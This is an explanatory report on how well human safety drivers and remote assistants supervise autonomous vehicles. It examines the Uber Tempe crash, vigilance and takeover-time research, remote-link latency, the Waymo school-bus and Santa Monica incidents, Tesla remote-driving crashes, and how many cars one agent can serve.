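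The alert came far too late to be useful because of how Uber had dealt with false alarms. Uber worried that the car would brake or swerve violently for hazards that didn't exist, which is a fair worry about software that makes many mistakes. So if avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. It didn't tell the driver that this delay had begun. After that, it braked hard only if that would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently. This meant that in the most urgent cases, avoiding the collision was left to the driver.

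Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test, a real XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly.

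### Where the driver was looking

Uber told its safety drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. A camera inside the car showed that Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened on the next lap. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She last looked down six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and looked up with about one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

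The NTSB found that Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no activity. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on a second phone while the first played the show on the passenger seat.

An attentive driver might have seen Herzberg in time. Video from the car shows her only in the last two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the street at night found it considerably brighter than the video suggests. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car at walking pace could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet away, though the officer knew to look. When the radar detected Herzberg, the car was still coming out of a bend, so even a careful driver might have missed her then. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the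 car was on the straight, 243 feet from where it hit her, and she was entering the next lane.

NTSB calculated that from there, a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. That slightly understates the time available, because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds of braking from the time left, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. By NTSB's figures, the car needed about 70 feet to stop, which gives the driver closer to 2.6 seconds. That is within the two to three seconds Exponent allowed for a driver to respond in the Cruise crash, so an attentive driver would have had a good chance of stopping in time, and otherwise would almost certainly have hit Herzberg more slowly.

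The board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency. It cited two further factors: Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

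There is strong evidence that Uber supervised its drivers poorly. The company filmed its drivers but rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and she had won a performance award a few months before the crash. Uber had also recently stopped putting a second person in each car, which allowed it to run more cars.

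The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Streaming a television show at work is also misconduct, and most people in the monitoring experiments did nothing like it. Complacency and misconduct can both explain what she did. A driver who watches television in an ordinary car will drift out of the lane within seconds, but Vasquez could look away for 26.5 seconds without incident, and each time nothing happened she learned to expect that looking away again would be safe.

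### Who took the blame

In March 2019 the prosecutor reviewing the case found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Fortune, 2019) and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer said that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee.

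Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people and automated systems share control, had already written about the case. She calls a person a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a system over which they had limited control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, this protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human. She found the same pattern after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early news reports concentrated on the operators' mistakes, though the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level and managers had ignored a recurring fault.

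The Tempe crash fits the idea only partly. The operators at Three Mile Island acted on misleading instruments, while Vasquez had a clear view of the road and working brakes. She could have chosen to watch, so some of the blame belongs to her. But she had no say in the one-second delay, the disabling of Volvo's automatic braking or the removal of her colleague, and she is the only person prosecutors charged. The NTSB was more even-handed than the courts and criticised Uber at length, though it also put the driver first among the causes.

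Punishing drivers is unlikely to raise *n* by much, whoever is to blame. The threat of prosecution may well discourage people from watching television, but it does less to prevent daydreaming, and Mackworth found that telling people to concentrate harder didn't help. Blaming the driver can also make supervision look like a better safeguard than it is, because people then attribute each missed failure to one bad employee.

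### What keeps people watching

Google distrusted human supervision well before the Tempe crash. In 2012 it let some employees commute on freeways in prototype self-driving cars. They promised to pay attention throughout and knew a camera was recording them. The company later reported that people had come to trust the cars very quickly, and that one had turned around to search the back seat at 65 mph. Elish writes that Google concluded it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", which arises when a car does all the driving except in the most difficult situations. The company set out to build a car that would never need its passenger to take over.

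These were ordinary commuters, and Google kept using trained safety drivers to test its cars, so its experience is stronger evidence against asking customers to supervise a car than against employing professionals to do it. But Vasquez was a professional with three weeks of training, and she behaved much as the commuters had.

After the crash, Uber put cameras in its cars that detected when a driver had looked away for several seconds, alerted the driver at once and sent a report to a supervisor. A camera set to three seconds would have alerted Vasquez at least seven times in the last three minutes of the trip. The final alert would have sounded about three seconds before impact, which is barely enough time, but the earlier ones might already have stopped her from looking down. Such cameras work well against phone use but less well against the vigilance decrement, because a person can face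 the road while thinking about something else.

Uber also returned to two-person crews, which Cruise was already using, according to Fortune (2019). If each person notices 70% of failures and their misses are unrelated, together they will notice 91%. The real gain is probably smaller, since both people sit through the same dull hours and each may rely on the other. The second person in Uber's original crews was also busy making notes on a laptop. The NTSB still thought that removing the second person had made testing riskier, in part because a colleague reminds the driver to do the job. The board said that the cameras and second operators together begin to address the failures of oversight, but it didn't say how many more hazards the crews noticed.

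The evidence for breaks is better, but they have to be frequent. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which people's detections fell much less and their reactions slowed much less when they had a 30-second pause every five minutes. Before the crash, Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of driving. After the crash, it limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift. Such limits help with tiredness, but the vigilance decrement sets in within half an hour, and Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes when the crash happened. A two-person crew could swap roles every 20 minutes or so, if it could stop somewhere safe to change seats.

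Another option is to plant test failures so that real ones are less surprising. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people trained with frequent signals later detected more than those trained with rare ones, even when signals were rare for both groups. In the invented example above, raising the share of failures from 1% to 10% would increase the proportion the driver catches from 10% to 46%, provided that planted failures look like real ones. It would also make the driver interrupt more normal moments. Remote operators could watch planted failures on video without endangering anyone, but making a car misbehave on a public road would create the danger that the driver is there to prevent.

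The remaining option is to give the person more to do. In some experiments with complicated displays, people watched for hours with little or no decline in performance, although they still missed signals, and too much extra work brought the decline back. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss adaptive automation, which shifts work between the person and the machine during operation. For example, the driver of a test car could take the wheel for ten minutes in every half hour, which would maintain their skills and feel for the road, but the car would be only as safe as its driver during that time.

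The 2025 review urges caution in applying any of these laboratory results to real work. Experimenters often make signals frequent, or false reports more likely, so that they have enough responses to analyse. A safety driver monitoring a good robot, by contrast, might have nothing to detect for months.

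## Whether there is time to act

An operator who has noticed a failure still needs time to do something about it. The third factor in the chain, *t*, is the probability that they have enough. Counting from the moment the failure becomes visible, they prevent the harm only if

noticing + understanding + deciding and moving + transmission both ways + the machine's response < time until harm

Slow noticing lowers *t* rather than *n*, because someone who notices too late has still noticed. For a person on board, transmission takes practically no time.

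### A car at 35 mph

Suppose a car is doing 35 mph (15.6 metres per second) when an obstacle comes into view and the car doesn't react. The road is dry, and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second (about 0.7 g). A person on board is watching the road with a foot near the brake. A remote watcher reacts just as quickly, but the video takes 250 milliseconds to arrive and the brake command takes another 250 milliseconds to reach the car.

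| Step | Time | Distance, on board | Distance, remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the watcher | 0.25 s, remote only | – | 3.9 m |
| Notices the obstacle | 0.5 s | 7.8 m | 7.8 m |
| Understands and decides | 0.7 s | 10.9 m | 10.9 m |
| Presses the brake | 0.3 s | 4.7 m | 4.7 m |
| Command reaches the car | 0.25 s, remote only | – | 3.9 m |
| Brakes take hold | 0.2 s | 3.1 m | 3.1 m |
| Car brakes to a stop | 2.2 s | 17.4 m | 17.4 m |
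| **Total** | 3.9 s or 4.4 s | **43.9 m** | **51.7 m** |

*Human and brake times are assumptions.*

The half-second transmission delay adds 7.8 metres to the stopping distance. If the obstacle is 43.9 metres away, the person on board stops just short of it, while the remote watcher's car hits it at about 23 mph, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

Driving more slowly can make up for the delay. At about 31 mph, the remote watcher's car would also stop within 43.9 metres. *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) proposes an algorithm that recommends lower speeds as the network gets slower.

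Both people in this example respond to the obstacle as soon as they can, as an ordinary driver would. But a supervisor also has to judge whether the robot is about to deal with the obstacle itself. If the car normally brakes at a gentle 3 metres per second squared, it starts braking 40.6 metres from an obstacle. The supervisor can't tell from the car's movement that it has missed this one until it reaches that point without braking, and by then the person on board is too close to stop. The car would hit the obstacle at about 15 mph with the person on board supervising, and at about 28 mph with the remote watcher.

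Supervisors can avoid this by always braking before the car would, but they would then constantly intervene when they didn't need to. The experienced operators in Jiang and colleagues' experiment could wait to see whether a stuck robot freed itself, but someone supervising a car at 35 mph doesn't have time to wait.

### Slower robots

A delivery robot on the pavement at 4 mph covers 1.8 metres per second. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the same remote watcher can stop it within 4.8 metres, of which it travels only 0.9 metres during the transmission delay. Even with a full second of delay each way, it would stop within 7.5 metres.

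But pavement robots work much closer to hazards. A robot one metre from the kerb and heading for the road will reach it in just over half a second, before even a person walking beside it could react. Falling objects give no more time, however slow the robot is. A cup that a robot arm drops from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds.

Real tests of remote driving have also led engineers to limit speed. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle whose steering could lag up to 750 milliseconds behind the remote driver's commands. Its developers considered it safe to operate below 20 km/h. During a 750-millisecond lag, the vehicle would travel 4.2 metres at 20 km/h and 11.7 metres at 35 mph (56 km/h). Signals to a rover on Mars take minutes each way, so the rover has to handle anything sudden by itself.

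### How long people take to take over

The example's human response time of 1.5 seconds is optimistic. Researchers have measured takeover times in many experiments, usually by letting a simulated car drive itself and then giving the person a reason to step in. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from a warning or a visible hazard until the person braked, steered or pressed a button.

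The average times reported for 520 groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of that spread reflects how much time people had. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. In urgent situations, where a collision was typically no more than eight seconds away, the mean was 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. If the person on board in the example took 2.25 seconds instead of 1.5, the car would need 55.6 metres to stop.

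In comparisons within studies, holding a phone or other device added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time people needed to take over, and having no warning added 0.58 seconds. People were also one second slower the first time they took over than the second time. Someone facing a silent failure gets no warning, and a safety driver in a reliable robot may be facing their first real emergency.

Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, so their averages probably understate how long drivers would take to respond in a first emergency. The averages also leave out anyone who never responded. But participants began with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, and a test driver who keeps both close to the controls should be quicker. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, where nobody gets hurt, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this makes people respond less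 urgently.

An average doesn't show how often people respond too slowly, and Zhang and colleagues stress that the unusually slow responses determine the risk of a collision. They found that conditions with longer average times also had more variation between people. To see how variation affects *t*, suppose an operator's takeover time averages 2.25 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.75 seconds, and that slow responses fall further from the average than fast ones.

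| Time left in which braking would still work | *t*, on board | *t*, remote (250 ms each way) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 42% | 14% |
| 3 seconds | 85% | 69% |
| 4 seconds | 97% | 94% |

*Invented example, with log-normally distributed takeover times.*

With two seconds left to act, even a person on board fails more than half the time, although their average response is only a quarter of a second too slow. Transmission delay makes a large difference when two or three seconds are left, but very little when four are left.

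### Touching the controls and driving well

A fast takeover isn't always safe. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who were short of time or mentally overloaded responded quickly but dangerously, braking or swerving hard. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites research showing that safety depends on how well the driver understands the situation as well as on takeover time. Researchers therefore also measure things like how far the car stays from the obstacle and how sharply it turns.

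Drivers who have longer to respond usually take longer and perform better (Liang, 2025). According to one earlier review discussed by Zhang and colleagues, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. According to another, ten seconds is adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to name a safe figure.

At 35 mph, a car travels 109 metres in seven seconds. A car that detects a problem that far ahead, such as missing lane markings, can give its driver reasonable warning. If the system fails without warning, the driver has only the time left after noticing the problem themselves. Braking in a straight line may still work, because it requires little understanding of the surrounding traffic. Swerving into the next lane without checking it could cause a different crash.

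### How far behind remote staff are

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for the average and worst-case latency between their vehicles and remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, reports their answers.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US staff), 250 ms (staff abroad) | – |
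| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Withheld | Withheld |
| Tesla | Withheld | Withheld |

*A dash means that Markey's office published no figure.*

These figures cover transmission only. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says its cars receive advice "a matter of seconds" after requesting it, including the time a person needs to read and answer. Waymo doesn't design these requests to prevent collisions, so an extra 100 milliseconds from abroad makes little difference. If its staff did have to stop cars in emergencies, the longer delay would add 3.1 metres to the stopping distance at 35 mph.

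Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave the same reason for withholding its figures. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that the truck should remain safe even if nobody answers its request. If that is true, latency is mostly an inconvenience. Tesla's refusal is harder to justify, because it told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort. Tesla reduces the danger by limiting this to 10 mph and checking the connection first, but a person steering a car still needs an up-to-date picture of the road.

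As with human response times, the worst-case network delay matters more than the average. At 35 mph, May Mobility's delay of 500 milliseconds in each direction would add 15.6 metres to an emergency stop. Mobile networks are erratic, and Neumeier, who measured them in Germany, concluded that remote driving was possible in principle but hard to offer at all times.

### Is 300 milliseconds dangerous?

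Markey's office wrote that research suggests 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous. It cited a 2019 study in which Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive in a simulator with delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds. According to *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), participants did not drive significantly worse at 150 milliseconds. They drove clearly worse at 300, especially when steering around pylons, though they often coped in simple or slow situations.

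Other experiments found changes at similar delays. Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 people with delays of up to 900 milliseconds and found that performance held steady up to 300 milliseconds. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found that people steering a small mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

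Still, 300 milliseconds isn't a fixed limit. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues added delays of 100 and 300 milliseconds to a simulator that already had a delay of about 413 milliseconds. The 25 participants found the work more demanding, but their driving got only modestly worse at total delays of roughly 500 to 700 milliseconds. Studies that count only the added delay will therefore put the threshold lower than studies that count the total delay.

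The evidence supports the claim that delays of this size make remote steering worse, particularly in difficult manoeuvres, but it doesn't establish how many more crashes they would cause. It also concerns remote driving rather than remote assistance, and Markey's office acknowledges that no research has found a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

Delay makes remote drivers overcorrect when they steer. A driver who sees the car drifting left steers right, but the car has already drifted further than the screen shows. The correction arrives late, so the driver sees no effect and steers harder, and the car swings too far the other way. Emergency braking doesn't have this problem. When the operator only has to press stop, each extra 100 milliseconds of delay adds 1.6 metres to the stopping distance at 35 mph, with no sudden change at 300 milliseconds.

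Germany has allowed tests of remotely driven vehicles on public roads since December 1, 2025. DLR (2025), the country's aerospace research centre, said more research was needed to make remote driving as good as driving from inside the vehicle.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

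The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It was daylight and the road was dry. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane, and the girl got out of the last one. She walked around the front of it and crossed the road quickly, coming out from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. It braked but hit her near its right front headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

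The NTSB describes no human involvement before the collision, and there was hardly time for any. Afterward, a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The model represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the danger (Waymo, 2022), so it should be harder to beat than a typical driver or a bored supervisor. But both the model and the car's reported impact speed come from Waymo, and the post doesn't give the response time used in the model.

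The speeds allow a rough check. If the car and the modelled human driver would both have braked at 7 metres per second squared, the car began braking about 3.6 metres before the point of impact, and the human would have begun about 1.3 metres before it. At 17 mph, that is a difference of only 0.3 seconds, and a computer could plausibly be that much faster than a person. By the same calculation, the modelled human would have been braking for only about 0.2 seconds before impact. Someone on board who reacted 0.2 seconds later than the modelled human would have hit her at the full 17 mph, and so would a remote watcher with half a second of transmission delay.

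A person on board was therefore unlikely to have done better by reacting to the girl, but might have done better by slowing down earlier. Safety experts told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that quick reactions prevent crashes, but so do context, judgment and driving experience. A parent who knows the street might expect children to run out between cars at drop-off time.

The 15 mph zone directly outside the school ended about 40 feet before the crash site. If the car had still been going 15 mph instead of 17 when the girl appeared, and had reacted and braked in the same way, it would have stopped before reaching her. This holds however hard it braked, because stopping from 15 mph takes less distance than slowing from 17 to 6, as the car did.

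A safety driver could have made that reduction without fast reflexes. But before anything had visibly gone wrong, they would have had to overrule a car that was already driving 8 mph below the limit.

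## When the robot asks a person for help

The Waymo car in Santa Monica had no safety driver. Waymo's cars instead contact a remote agent when the software is uncertain what to do. Nobody has to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, but the software has to detect when it needs help.

### What happens when a car asks

Waymo described the process in its February 2026 letter to Markey:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do this as an extra check even when the software could confidently proceed.
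2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free agent with the right certification for that type of question.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers. Some requests need only a quick check, such as whether anyone is in the car, while others need a path around an obstacle.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors currently show, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to a common pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

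In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a path, but the car had spotted a cyclist about to enter it and waited for the road to clear. Waymo says its cars resolve "a vast majority" of their requests themselves before an agent answers.

The other companies' letters give more detail about what the person sees. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the car's planned next move. Motional's staff see only the outside of the car, along with the car's proposed plan. They can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area.

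Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for its 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, where a specialist team also deals with collisions and the police. No agent continuously watches a car or group of cars.

An agent who receives a request knows that something needs attention, but has to understand the scene without having seen the previous minute of driving. Waymo grades its agents on both speed and accuracy. Grading them on speed could encourage hasty answers, although an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses their certification and has to retrain.

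### Problems the car doesn't suspect

A remote agent who helps only when the car asks won't learn of a problem the car hasn't detected. In July 2026, Waymo recalled cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists failure to recognise the construction zone as one of the causes. A car that hasn't recognised a construction zone has no reason to ask about it, but a safety driver in the car could see the cones.

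Sometimes there are signs that the software may be wrong, but too little time to ask a person for help. In Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg, which was a good reason to ask. But even an answer within a few seconds might have come too late.

Engineers can program a car to ask for help at a lower level of doubt, but this has the same drawback as telling a safety driver to step in more readily. Each additional question takes up an agent's time and gives the agent another chance to answer wrongly.

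### The school bus in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, and Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the fault affected software from the August 20 release up to the November 5 release, which suggests that an update introduced it.

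Waymo had already installed new software by the time it filed the recall. But according to The Robot Report, the Austin school district said five incidents happened after Waymo assured it that updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop running its cars while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused because it thought its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

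At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus was stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. It was daylight, the weather was clear and no barrier divided the road. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next.

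Three cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a request to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

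### Separating the agent's error from the software's

The agent gave the wrong answer to a simple question, and the NTSB has not yet explained why. The steady traffic past the bus may have made its signals look inactive, but that is a guess. The agent probably had a US driver's licence and a current picture, though the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether either was lacking. According to the office's findings, the Waymo staff who don't need US licences are overseas, and this agent was in Michigan. Transmission to Waymo's US centres typically takes a fraction of a second, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove away.

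The software made two errors of its own. It couldn't tell whether a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms had active signals, and it then took a single "No" as enough reason to go. The recall concerned a different fault, in which the software let cars start moving again too early. On January 12, the car stopped correctly, then drove on after receiving bad advice.

A simple calculation shows why one "No" may not be enough. Suppose the software is 90% sure that the signals are active, and agents answer this kind of question wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

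(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

With these invented numbers, a car that always obeyed the agent would illegally pass a bus about one in six times it heard "No". If a second agent also said "No" and the two agents' mistakes were unrelated, the probability of an illegal pass would fall to about 0.4%. A stricter rule would keep the car stopped while its cameras detected an extended stop arm, whatever the agent said. A mistaken stop would delay the car by a minute or so, which is better than risking hitting a child.

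It isn't clear that the agent made things worse. If the car would otherwise have waited, the agent's answer caused the violation and counts toward μ, the harm an operator adds. But Waymo's cars had passed other buses after the November update, so this one might have set off without any advice.

### Has Waymo fixed the problem?

Two days later, another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus serving a special-needs route. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating its cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Austin's schools recorded 19 incidents in the 2025 school year, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).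 Atlanta's schools reported six.

St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo replied it had received no school bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The absence of citations is also weak evidence about places where nobody is checking. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone happening to see the car.

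The five human drivers who passed the bus on Oltorf Street show that people break this law too. Koopman nevertheless makes a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's record with school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He also says Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars during school bus hours, or used bus-tracking apps to route cars away from the buses. A safety driver would have had an easy task here, because the car had already stopped and only had to stay still.

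### When the distant person drives

Tesla gives its remote staff more control over its cars than the other six companies that Markey questioned. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist move a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. The company said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training. The other five companies say their staff cannot drive the cars.

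When a Tesla asks for help, the agent can nudge it forward or backward, change its route or restart its systems. If none of this works, the agent can drive the car at up to 10 mph to move it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Tesla told Markey in a letter that the car must be going no faster than 2 mph when the agent takes control.

Markey had asked each company to describe any crash in which remote assistance had played a part. Tesla's letter of March 26, 2026 didn't answer that question, although two such crashes had already happened. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that they became public in May, when Tesla stopped withholding the descriptions in its crash reports to NHTSA. Three more have become public since then.

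| Date and place | What the remote driver was doing | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Moving a car that wouldn't go forward | A metal fence, after climbing a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Helping with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Getting a car out of a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
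| August 2026, Dallas | Moving a car stuck between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | Driving through an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | About 1 mph |

*From Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA.*

In each of the first two crashes, a safety monitor was on board and had asked for the help. The monitor in the July 2025 crash suffered minor injuries, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*. Details of the Houston crash come from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), and details of the August crashes come from Lambert's *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (2026).

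These are clear examples of μ, because at least four of the cars had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took over. A car stopped on a dead-end road is a nuisance, but it is unlikely to hit anything. The takeover got the car moving and created the risk of a collision. That risk may be worth taking when a stopped car is blocking an ambulance or standing in fast traffic, but in Houston there was probably time to send someone.

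The speed limit kept the damage small but did not prevent the crashes. During a half-second delay in the link, a car would travel two metres at 9 mph but only nine centimetres at 0.4 mph. In Dallas, the remote driver therefore probably had more trouble judging the gap than reacting in time. A person standing beside the car could have looked at the gap directly.

Lambert notes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. That has to be true, because companies don't file crash reports for takeovers that go well. Five crashes would be a poor record for 500 takeovers but a much better one for 50,000, and Tesla hasn't said how many takeovers there have been.

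Tesla had reported 43 robotaxi crashes by November 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog critical of the company. Remote drivers were in control in five of them, about 12%. If Tesla is right that remote driving is rare, those five crashes came from a very small share of its driving, which suggests a high crash rate per mile. But remote drivers take over in awkward places where the software has already failed to proceed, so a high rate wouldn't show that they drive worse than the software would have there.

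Motorhead also found no mention of remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. That is expected, since neither company lets its staff drive cars remotely in normal service. If a remote agent's bad advice led to a crash, the software would still have been driving, so the lack of remote driving in these reports doesn't show that advice is harmless.

### How many robots one person can help

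A safety driver watches one car, while Waymo has one agent on duty for every 43. Engineers call the number of robots that one person can serve the fan-out. Suppose a robot can be left alone for a time *A* and then needs a person for a time *R*. In each cycle of length *A* + *R*, it occupies the person for *R*, so one person can serve

(*A* + *R*) / *R* = 1 + *A* / *R*

robots.

| Time left alone | Time per request | Robots per person |
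|---|---|---|
| None (continuous watching) | – | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 11 |
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 13 |
| 60 minutes | 1 minute | 61 |

*Invented times.*

Halving the time each request takes increases the number of cars one agent can handle almost as much as doubling the time between requests. A company can therefore assign more cars to each agent by giving its agents better screens, without improving the cars' driving.

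For this reason, Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per agent doesn't show how often the cars need help. If each request took 30 seconds and all 3,000 cars were on the road, the agents could keep up with every car asking for help every 21.5 minutes. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, so the agents could answer at most about one request every 2.8 miles. The true rate may be far lower. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen materially, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff step in.

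Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around obstacles. It doesn't show that they ask for help less often overall, because requests of other kinds may have increased.

Fan-out is also a poor guide to safety because it measures how many robots a person can keep moving, which may be many more than they can keep safe. *A* is normally measured as the time until the robot asks for help. A robot that never notices its own failures never asks, so by this formula one person could serve an unlimited number of such robots.

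It also assumes that requests never overlap. Real requests arrive irregularly, so some have to wait. If requests arrive at random and vary in length but average 30 seconds, cars wait an average of 4.5 minutes for a single agent who is busy 90% of the time. Sharing requests among many agents nearly eliminates the wait. With 70 agents, each also busy 90% of the time, it averages little more than a second, because someone is nearly always about to become free.

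### When many cars ask at once

A large pool works only when the cars' problems are unrelated. A power cut can give cars across a city the same problem at once, because it puts out the traffic lights at many junctions. One in San Francisco in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo cars, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

Suppose 1,600 cars normally ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds. About seven agents could handle the work, so 70 would seem like plenty. If the traffic lights then go out and every car asks at once, 70 agents would need more than 11 minutes to answer them all. Answering them within one minute would take 800 agents. Some cars would also have to ask again at the next junction without working lights.

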